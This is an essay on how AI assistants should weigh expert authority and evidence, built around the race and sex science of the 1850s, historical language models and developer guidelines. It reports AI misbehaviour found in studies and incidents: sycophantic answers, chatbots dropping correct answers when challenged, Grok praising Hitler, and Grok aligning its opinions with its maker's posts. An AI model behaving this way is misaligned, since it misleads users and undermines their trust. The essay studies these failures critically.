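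Later text also gets into the training data by accident. Levine and colleagues admit that talkie can describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues found that TypewriterLM could say something correct about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced this to a library catalogue that dated a journal by its first volume, so much later volumes passed the date filter. Such leaks are rare. On their test of historical events, no model gave correct information about more than 0.9 per cent of events after its cutoff. But Luo and colleagues note that the test could miss leaked social values, which would matter more here than a leaked date.

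Tuning creates a similar problem. To teach talkie to answer questions, Levine and colleagues started with etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had one present-day Claude model score talkie's replies and another converse with it, and they acknowledge that this shaped its behaviour anachronistically. An earlier version spoke in lists after tuning. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing talkie* that the makers of Mr. Chatterbox, a smaller Victorian model, also used modern models to help.

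Luo and colleagues took more care with TypewriterLM's sample answers, limiting each to words from a pre-1913 passage and a short list of words such as "the" and "this". But a Claude model wrote the questions for the first thousand answers, and a modern model helped decide which examples were good enough to keep. The model used for selection could have favoured passages that sound reasonable today without adding any modern words.

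Print also over-represents professional men. In TimeCapsule's collection, "he", "him" and "his" appear about five times as often as the feminine pronouns. Breen asked talkie seventy times about its profession, age and home. It nearly always described a man, often in London, and the professions included physician, journalist and gentleman. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Chronologic* about their own test of historical models, which relies mainly on published writing and therefore on elite experience. An assistant in 1855 would have had the same bias, so removing it would make the test less realistic. But the bias makes it hard to tell whether a model calls women unfit because doctors said so or because men wrote most of the books.

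The models are also weak. Luo and colleagues asked each model about historical events and counted an answer as right only if it gave the correct year and added correct information. For events before each model's cutoff, talkie got 34.5 per cent right, the better of the two tuned versions of TypewriterLM got 6.2 per cent, and TimeCapsule got none of 394. TimeCapsule, the model with the most suitable date, therefore can't be trusted to report what anyone taught.

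One cause is poor scanning. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books learned 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. Newer transcription software makes fewer mistakes, but it sometimes inserts modern facts.

Present-day models are much better at imitating the period. Underwood and colleagues wrote 866 questions from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930, and scored some of the answers for how well they fitted a particular writer's situation. Authentic answers averaged 90, compared with 71.4 for GPT-6 Astra and 32.9 for talkie. The modern models still tended towards caricature, for example by making female characters exaggeratedly pious.

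Underwood and colleagues suggest that the first convincing historical chatbots may be modern models that can criticise their own pastiche. Such models could work well for teaching, but they wouldn't help with the 1855 test, because the answers of a model trained on later refutations of Morton's conclusions can't show whether a deference rule would have protected someone who hadn't seen those refutations.

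### An experiment that could be done

Yakura and colleagues observe that no available model differs from a period-trained one only in its training cutoff. Researchers could fix this by training a set of small models the same way, changing one thing at a time. Hosseini, Beelen and colleagues set a precedent in *Neural Language Models for Nineteenth-Century English* (2021) by training separate models on different slices of nineteenth-century text.

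Suppose the researchers train nine models, three for each of the cutoff dates 1840, 1855 and 1875. For each date, one model gets no medical or scientific text, one gets the usual share and one gets three times that share. The researchers then tune three versions of each model on sample answers from the period's books, one version with answers that follow the local rule, one the poll rule and one the evidence rule. They would then have 27 versions to compare.

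The computing would be cheap. Training TimeCapsule took 118 hours on one rented processor, so nine such runs would cost about $3,200 if the processor rents for $3 an hour. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* reports a cost of $1,440 for training a smaller model on books from 1880 to 1914.

Finding enough text would be harder. Medicine and science account for about 9 per cent of TimeCapsule's documents, or about 1.4 billion of the collection's 16 billion words if those documents are of average length. A collection with three times that share could hold at most about 5.3 billion words, and fewer for the earlier cutoffs. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers would have to shrink the other collections to the same size, and the resulting models would probably be even weaker than TimeCapsule. They could instead repeat the expert texts during training, but the models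 might then memorise them.

The questions should include a few on race and sex and perhaps 200 ordinary claims drawn at random from textbooks of the 1850s. If a model answers 90 per cent of those 200 correctly, the margin of error is about four percentage points, which is small enough to detect a rule that makes an assistant much worse on ordinary subjects. The researchers could also compare the probabilities each model assigns to two sentences that differ only in whether they say women can or can't learn medicine. Underwood and colleagues use a version of this method, which works even when a model can't write a sensible reply. To check that a bad answer reflects the period and not a small model's incompetence, the researchers would need a matching model trained on modern text, like the one listed on talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*.

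If the models called women unfit just as often when trained without the medical books, the doctors had probably added little to what everyone else was printing. If the claim became more frequent as the share of medical text rose, expert writing was making the bias worse. A difference between the three kinds of tuning would show how much the deference rule matters. The evidence rule would be the hardest to test, since models this small can't evaluate arguments. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, but much of that text dates from after 1855.

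### ProgressGym's models of nine centuries

For ProgressGym (2024), Qiu, Zhang and colleagues further trained a separate copy of Meta's Llama 3 on text from each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. They did this with two sizes of model, producing 18 in all, and asked the models questions designed to reveal their moral views. The team then set three tasks for methods of aligning AI: following values as they change from century to century, predicting the next change, and coping with the fact that an AI system also influences the people it learns from.

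Building on Llama 3 produced fluent models even for centuries with little surviving text. But Llama 3 had already learned from the modern web, so nobody can tell how much of a "nineteenth-century" answer comes from nineteenth-century sources. A whole century is also too long a period for questions about expert opinion, because it combines Morton's tables with the work of the first generations of women doctors. ProgressGym is better suited to its intended purpose, comparing methods for tracking values as they change, than to finding out what an assistant would have said in a given year.

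Some of the team went on to study the third task. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Qiu and colleagues argued that chatbots learn people's beliefs and repeat them to users, which can entrench those beliefs. They found that the variety of ideas in people's conversations with ChatGPT dropped after OpenAI released new versions. This is consistent with their theory, but a new version may also attract different users or kinds of work.

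### Chatbots and race-based medicine

In 2023 chatbots were still repeating medical claims about race that specialists had abandoned. In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. They asked each model nine questions, five times each. The questions included how to calculate kidney function and a Black man's lung capacity, and whether Black and white people's skin differs in thickness.

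All four chatbots gave some answers that relied on race-based medicine, and the same question could get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. Answers from both versions of GPT justified the race adjustment for kidney function with the claim that Black people have more muscle.

The models deferred to outdated expert opinion. Textbooks, papers and laboratory websites had printed the old formula for two decades and had rejected it for only two years. A model that learns from all of them will tend to repeat the older view unless its makers correct it. The study shows that the four models, all now obsolete, made such errors. It can't show how often patients encountered them, because its 180 answers were to questions chosen to provoke errors.

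More recent research has mostly tested whether models treat patients differently, which a model could do even if it correctly answers questions about the withdrawn kidney formula. *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar et al., 2025) tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases. Each case was rewritten to describe patients of different races, incomes, housing situations and sexual orientations, without changing the medical facts. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for some groups, including patients described as Black and homeless.

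Language models can also treat withdrawn research as sound. *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?* (Thelwall and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini on 217 well-publicised papers that journals had retracted or that had other serious problems. The researchers asked the model to judge the quality of each paper 30 times, and none of the 6,510 replies mentioned a retraction or any other serious concern. They also asked it ten times whether each of 61 claims from retracted papers was true, and about two-thirds of the replies were positive.

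A claim in a retracted paper can still be true, so not all of those replies were wrong. GPT-4o mini was also a small, cheap model, and an assistant that searches the web could find a retraction notice if it looked for one. But the first result is hard to excuse, because someone asking about a paper's quality would want to know that the journal had retracted it.

### Whether a credential changes the answer

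Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *SycEval*, tested whether chatbots keep a correct answer when somebody objects. They asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro questions in mathematics and medicine, then challenged the answers. Some challenges simply contradicted the answer, while others appealed to authority or added a citation and an abstract. The chatbots changed their answers to match the challenge in 58 per cent of cases, going from wrong to right in about 44 per cent of all cases and from right to wrong in about 15 per cent. They were most likely to abandon a correct answer when the challenge included a citation.

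Changing an answer because of a published study is often sensible, so the 58 per cent figure is weak evidence of undue deference by itself. The 15 per cent figure is more worrying, because the chatbots had first given the right answer and the supposed source contained no good reason to drop it. Someone in 1855 could have challenged a correct answer about women's abilities in the same way, by citing Carpenter's textbook.

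In a larger study, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026, Omar and colleagues tested 20 models on false medical claims. The models accepted about 32 per cent of the claims when presented neutrally, about 35 per cent with an appeal to authority, such as a senior doctor's endorsement, and 12 per cent with an appeal to popular belief. They also accepted 46 per cent of the false recommendations planted in real hospital notes, but only 9 per cent of the false claims from social media.

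The endorsement made a small difference, and the hospital notes made a much larger one. Part of that gap may come from the claims themselves, since a wrong instruction in a discharge note can look more plausible than a rumour on a forum. It's also reasonable to trust a hospital record more than a stranger's post. Still, these models had become more resistant to popular belief than to medical authority. In New Orleans in 1851, they would have given a user some protection from gossip but less from Cartwright's report.

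Older models seemed to pay less attention to signs of expertise. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) showed models pairs of web pages that disagreed about a contested question. The models mostly followed the page more relevant to the question's wording, and scientific references or a neutral tone made little difference. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a web page with footnotes is a much weaker sign of authority than a hospital record.

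Assistants can also overstate scientific findings even when nobody is arguing with them. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original papers. The models often dropped limits that the researchers had stated, turning "the treatment helped the patients in this study" into "the treatment helps patients". Their summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to generalise too broadly, and asking for accuracy made the problem worse. A summary of Clarke's work with this flaw would leave out that he had described only seven young women.

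## Deference rules for present-day assistants

An assistant that overstates a scientific finding is probably breaking its maker's rules. OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude) publish long documents on how their models should behave, including how they should treat experts, evidence and moral disagreement.

### What developers publish

The table gives the main instructions in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) and Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026).

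| Subject | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support | Match confidence to evidence and sound reasoning |
| Experts and official bodies | Use reliable sources | Stay calibrated even against official scientific or government bodies, and disagree with experts when there is good reason |
| Contested subjects | Give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and its evidence | Present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus |
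| Moral questions | Take no stance by default, but say clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong | Treat ethics as an open inquiry, and generally keep unsolicited political opinions out of answers |

OpenAI has since revised its document. According to its *Model Release Notes*, an update of 18 August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. A question that assumes women are less intelligent than men would contain such a premise.

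OpenAI's instruction on contested subjects works well when the most widely accepted view also has the best evidence. In 1855 the claim that women were unfit for medicine was widely accepted but poorly supported. An assistant following the instruction then would have had to weigh acceptance and evidence without guidance on which counted for more.

The instruction on moral questions has a similar gap, because a list of exceptions protects users only from wrongs that its writers already recognise. OpenAI gives "Should slavery be legal?" as an example of a question with a plain answer, and "Should euthanasia be legal?" as one where the assistant describes laws, norms and opinions without taking sides. In 1855 slavery was legal in fifteen states and was dividing Congress, so an American developer would very likely have grouped it with euthanasia.

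Other parts of the document would have helped the woman refused by a medical school. OpenAI wants assistants to report average test scores by race when a user asks, with a note on causes such as income and schooling, and considers it a mistake to refuse. It also wants them to give identical proofs the same mark whether the student is called Mike or Maria. An assistant that followed both instructions would have told her what anatomists had measured and judged her by her own examination papers.

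OpenAI tells assistants to inform users about medical matters but leave definitive advice to licensed professionals. For a pregnant woman in Philadelphia in 1855, that professional might have been Charles Meigs, who denied that doctors spread childbed fever. An assistant following this rule could have protected her only if, before referring her to Meigs, it had told her about Oliver Wendell Holmes's evidence that doctors did spread it.

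Anthropic gives its model more room to disagree with authorities, and calls deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice". It prefers good judgement to strict rules, but grants that rules make violations easier to identify. Losing that advantage matters here, because an assistant with such permission in 1855 might have sided with either Humboldt or Morton, and an outsider would have struggled to show that either answer broke the instructions.

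OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution both describe aims for model behavior. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls the Model Spec a "north star" and presents tests of how well models follow it. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution.

Google publishes much shorter guidelines for its Gemini app. They rule out harmful medical information that conflicts with established scientific or medical consensus, and by default call for several viewpoints on political, religious and moral questions. The medical rule would block much quackery, but it would also have stopped an assistant in London in 1855 from passing on John Snow's advice about water if the assistant had taken the General Board of Health's view of cholera as the consensus.

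Elon Musk's company xAI told its assistant, Grok, to defer less. The instructions it began publishing in May 2025 told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". In July it added that Grok should not shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler on X. The company removed the line and later blamed a batch of outdated instructions, so it isn't clear that this line was responsible. Still, telling an assistant to stop deferring does not make it better at weighing evidence.

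### The US order on "woke AI"

President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, sets further rules for language models that federal agencies buy. Its first principle requires models to be truthful, to put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Its second requires them to be neutral and nonpartisan, and bars developers from deliberately building in ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

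The order names diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as the main ideology to keep out. It defines DEI to include suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex, and using concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. An assistant can obey the ban on suppressing facts and still answer well about the 1850s, since an honest answer would give Morton's averages and explain what they left unproved. The ban on concepts is harder to apply, because whether someone was unconsciously biased can be a factual question. Gould accused Morton of unconscious bias, and other researchers remeasured hundreds of skulls to test the claim.

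A user who asked about that dispute would presumably get an answer, because the order allows judgements that users prompt. It is less clear how an agency would treat an unprompted remark that the race multiplier in the kidney formula had delayed transplants for Black patients. The remark reports a finding, and a sensible official would treat it that way. But if an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke these terms, it can charge the vendor for removing the system, so a cautious vendor may prefer its model to say less.

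The order's best feature is disclosure. A vendor can comply by showing the agency its model's instructions, specifications or test results, without handing over the model. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write the two principles into contracts, ask vendors for documents such as usage policies and model descriptions, and give users a way to report bad answers. Ordinary customers have less protection. For example, OpenAI lets a business instruct the assistant to argue against affirmative action, and notes that the user may not know about the instruction.

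### The CDC's page on autism

The order calls for scientific objectivity but doesn't specify who has authority on scientific questions. This gap became urgent four months later, on 19 November 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main American public health agency, rewrote its web page on vaccines and autism. The CDC had previously stated on the page that vaccines do not cause autism. It now called this "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. The old heading stayed on the page, with an asterisk leading to a note that the agency had kept it under an agreement with the chairman of the Senate health committee.

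Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a long-standing critic of vaccines, told the *New York Times* that he had ordered the change. The American Academy of Pediatrics and many other medical bodies rejected the new text. In December a World Health Organization committee reviewed the research again and found no causal link.

An assistant that simply repeated the CDC would have reversed its answer overnight, although the research had hardly changed. The 1840 census also had official authority, despite the errors Jarvis found.

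Distrusting all official bodies would be as crude as deferring to all of them. Until November 2025 the CDC and the research community agreed, and the British officials who promoted vaccination in the 1850s were right that it worked. An assistant can avoid both mistakes by saying which body holds a view, when it adopted that view, and whether the researchers who study the question share it.

### A rule in seven steps

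A better deference rule would specify what an assistant should do when authorities conflict or when their agreement is poor evidence. One version has seven steps.

1. Separate the factual claim from any conclusion about how people should be treated.
2. Name whose consensus it is, where and at what date.
3. Say what the evidence measures, and what it leaves unproved.
4. Check published data where a check is possible.
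5. Report dissent by qualified people, with their reasons.
6. Note whether the field excluded the people whom the claim describes, or had an interest in the answer.
7. State how confident the answer is, and what finding would change it.

| Step | Error of the 1850s | Cost today | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fact and moral conclusion | Calhoun used insanity figures to defend slavery | Can sound evasive to a user who wants one answer | Reverse a reported group average and see whether the advice to one applicant changes |
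| 2. Whose consensus | Authorities in Boston and London taught different origins for the races | Longer answers that go out of date | Attribute the same evidence to different bodies and compare the verdicts |
| 3. What the evidence measures | Skull capacity passed for intellect | Users may mistake routine caution for doubt | Supply papers that claim more than their data support and count the gaps it reports |
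| 4. Checking data | The census listed insane residents in towns with no Black population | Time, computing and false alarms | Plant impossible figures in some tables and leave others clean |
| 5. Qualified dissent | Readers of Morton could miss Tiedemann and Prichard | Can make a fringe look large | Ask dissenters whether they recognise their case, and readers how many experts they think share it |
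| 6. Exclusion and interest | Medical schools refused women, then cited the lack of women doctors | Can cast doubt on sound work | Add a funding note and see whether the assistant checks harder or just rejects the finding |
| 7. Confidence | Cartwright's theory fitted every possible escape | Figures that look more exact than they are | Compare stated confidence with later results |

The assistant should work through the seven steps before it answers, but show the user only what would change their understanding. For most questions, such as the boiling point of water, it will have nothing to add to the answer. It should use the steps on every subject, even though limiting them to race and sex would take less work, because that limit would protect people only against the errors of the 1850s, and the next bad consensus may concern something else.

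Some of the tests need two scores. Suppose a tester gives an assistant 100 tables, ten of which contain an impossible figure. If the assistant flags nine of those ten and also nine of the 90 clean tables, it has found nearly every error, but half of its warnings are wrong. For the second step, a tester could give the assistant the CDC's page as it read before and after November 2025, along with the same set of studies. The assistant should report that the page changed and reach the same conclusion both times.

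The fifth step covers only qualified dissenters, so it would have left out Sojourner Truth and the runaways. The third and fourth steps partly make up for this because they apply to any argument or count, whoever made it. First-hand testimony is harder to check, but the assistant should still look for it from the people it is making claims about.

Because a rule this long could easily have been fitted to the cases of the 1850s, the tests above mostly use new material.

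### A firm answer: vaccines and autism

Suppose a parent asks whether vaccines cause autism, and mentions the CDC's page. Under the rule an assistant might reply:

> No. Researchers in several countries have looked for a link in very large groups of children and found none. Researchers in Denmark followed more than 650,000 children, and those who had the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine were no more likely to be diagnosed with autism than those who hadn't. The CDC changed its website in November 2025 to say that studies haven't ruled out a link. Studies can never rule out a tiny effect, and most medical bodies rejected the change. Researchers have studied some infant vaccines less than MMR, but they have no good evidence that any of them causes autism. If well-run studies by separate teams found more autism among vaccinated children, the answer would change.

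The Danish figures come from a 2019 study by Anders Hviid and colleagues. The data were compatible with anything from 15 per cent fewer autism diagnoses among vaccinated children to 2 per cent more. About 1 per cent of the children had autism, so the largest increase the study did not rule out would be roughly two extra cases in every 10,000 children.

The assistant leaves most of what it checked out of its answer. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls a drug company, helped pay for the study, but the company doesn't make the vaccine, and several other teams without that funding reached the same result. The assistant can therefore leave the funding out unless the parent asks. It also doesn't tell the parent that refusing vaccines is wicked or that the law should compel anyone to vaccinate, because those are separate questions. If the parent then asks what to do, the assistant should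 say plainly that measles is dangerous and the vaccine is much safer.

### An unsettled answer: women in computing

Now suppose a student asks whether there are few women in computing because men and women are born different.

> Biology may be part of the reason, but nobody knows how much. Men and women differ little in average mathematical ability. They differ more in their stated interests. On average, men prefer working with things and women prefer working with people. Researchers disagree about how much of that difference is inborn. Girls exposed to unusually high levels of male hormones before birth tend to be more interested in typically male jobs, which suggests that biology plays some part. But women's share of American computing degrees fell from 37 per cent in 1984 to about 18 per cent in 2010, much too fast for biology to explain. Women in technical jobs also report discrimination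 far more often than men do. None of this shows whether you would be good at computing or enjoy it.

The evidence for these claims varies in strength. The gap in interests is well established. A 2009 analysis of pooled results from about half a million people found a difference of 0.93 standard deviations, so if one man and one woman were picked at random, the man would lean further towards things rather than people about 74 times in 100. The hormone studies are small, and the girls' families knew about their condition and may have treated them differently. In a 2017 American survey, half the women in science and technology jobs reported discrimination because of their sex, compared with about a fifth of the men, but a survey can't show how many women discrimination kept out of the field.

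Meigs addressed a similar question when he attributed the lack of great works by women to their nature. An assistant that answered "biology" would repeat his mistake, and one that answered "discrimination" would also claim to know more than researchers do. The last sentence of the reply matters most to the student, and it would remain true whatever the research found.

### False balance and flattery

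Reporting dissent can mislead people even when every sentence is accurate. In 2016 the psychologist Derek Koehler showed people how many economists took each side of various questions, and showed some participants a comment from each side as well. Those who read the comments saw less difference between questions on which most economists agreed and questions on which they were evenly split, even though they also had the numbers. An assistant that adds "but some scientists disagree" to an answer about vaccines would probably have the same effect.

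The vaccine reply limits the damage by giving the conclusion first and explaining what is wrong with the CDC's argument. OpenAI also warns assistants against false neutrality where no valid opposing view exists. But somebody has to decide which views are valid, and a medical professor in 1855 would have said there was no valid case for women surgeons. The only protection is to judge views by the evidence, which is why the third and fourth steps come before the fifth.

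Cranks pose a different problem. A man who believes he has refuted relativity already thinks that physicians and physicists close ranks against outsiders, and the sixth step helps him express that belief better. Assistants also tend to tell people what they want to hear. *SpecEval* (2025) reports that an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model excessively sycophantic, although the company's own rules discouraged this. OpenAI blamed changes that included rewarding the model for users' thumbs-up ratings.

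Anthropic suggests imagining 1,000 people who all send the same message and choosing the reply that would be best for the whole group. Suppose 1,000 people say they have overturned an established theory and five of them are right, which is probably an overestimate. Praising them all would mislead 995. If the assistant instead tells each person which observation the new theory must explain and what test could prove it wrong, the 995 learn something and the five lose very little. An assistant that asked Snow for such a test would have helped him, because he had one.

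The sixth step should also be read narrowly. Journals that reject a man's papers have not excluded him as medical schools excluded women, who could not sit the examination. To check for flattery, a tester can give the assistant the same claim twice, once as a believer and once as a sceptic, and compare the two verdicts.

### Bias and repeated errors

All seven steps rely on the assistant's judgement, which its makers shaped. In July 2025 users noticed that a new version of Grok sometimes searched for Elon Musk's posts before giving its opinion on contested subjects. The company said the model had reasoned that it should align itself with its maker, and changed the model's instructions. Users could see those searches, but a bias that comes from the training text or from the people who rated sample answers leaves no similar record.

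Deferring to experts doesn't remove this bias, because the assistant still chooses which experts to follow, but it does make the choice easier to inspect. A reader can check the claim "most kidney specialists use this formula", whereas "the evidence favours this formula" may rest on several doubtful steps that the reader can't see. An assistant that weighs evidence therefore has to show its working, including the figures it used and where they came from.

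An assistant's errors can do more harm than one doctor's because it gives millions of people the same answer at once. In the 1850s, a New Orleans doctor who believed Cartwright could mislead his own patients, but a reader who crossed the Atlantic would have met people who taught something else. Anthropic worries about both duplicated errors and a "homogenization of views".

This objection applies to deferring assistants too. A model that had faithfully repeated the census would have spread Calhoun's argument much faster than the *Southern Literary Messenger* did. However, other people already know about the experts' published errors and may be working to correct them, while an error the assistant invents can spread before anyone has heard of it. Developers can also correct every copy at once, which no textbook publisher could do. But few users would learn that an answer they received last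 year was wrong, so developers should keep a public list of corrected answers on important subjects.

The lock-in that Qiu and colleagues described could also affect experts. They now consult assistants too, and when an assistant repeats their own opinion, they may take it as confirmation.

### When an assistant should rely on its own analysis

Some assistants can now search the literature, run programs and reanalyse data, so they could do much of what Jarvis and Alice Lee did. The first reason to let them rely more on their own analysis is that checking takes them little effort. Few people had the patience to check the census as Jarvis did, but a program can compare two of its columns in seconds, and an assistant can do this for every table it cites. An assistant also doesn't need a professor's approval or have years of its own research to defend.

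An assistant can also read across fields, whereas a zoologist in 1855 might not have known the asylum records, and a physician might not have known the work on hybrids.

But an assistant learned most of what it knows from experts, so its analysis may repeat their assumptions while seeming independent. It also sees mainly what people wrote down. The brain anatomists who told Helen Gardener privately that Hammond was wrong had not said so in print, and no reanalysis can recover Morton's missing notes. A specialist who has examined patients or worked in the laboratory knows things that are never published.

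Anthropic gives further reasons for caution about drastic action, such as reporting a suspected fraud to the authorities. Its model often lacks the wider context, can't always verify what people tell it or consult colleagues, and may be the target of deliberate deception. A chain of reasonable-looking steps can also end in a harmful conclusion. Most of these reasons apply to factual judgements too. Anthropic says it expects to allow more independence as tools for checking and sharing context improve.

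Developers could settle part of the dispute by recording both answers whenever an assistant's analysis disagrees with the experts, then checking which was right once better evidence arrives. If 200 such disagreements are eventually resolved and the assistant was right in 120 of them, its success rate is 60 per cent, with a margin of error of about seven points. That would be good evidence that the assistant was right more often than the experts when they disagreed. Developers would need a separate record for each field, because an assistant that is good at finding statistical mistakes may not have good judgement about surgery.

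This scheme's weakness is that some questions take much longer to resolve than others. A disputed drug trial may be resolved in three years, but the claim that women were unfit for medicine took decades to resolve. An excellent record on drug trials would not show how well an assistant judges questions of that slower kind.

For now, it seems right to let assistants rely on their own work for checks that a user can repeat, such as arithmetic, comparisons between a paper's data and its conclusions, and searches for withdrawn studies. When an assistant's analysis disagrees with the specialists' conclusion, it should give both conclusions, label its own and explain the disagreement. It should be more cautious about acting on its conclusion than about stating it. If a hospital's assistant had doubted the race multiplier in kidney function estimates in 2019, it should have told the doctor and shown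 the estimate with and without it. If it had silently changed the number, the doctor could not have known which formula was used, and a mistake in the assistant's reasoning would have gone into every patient's record.
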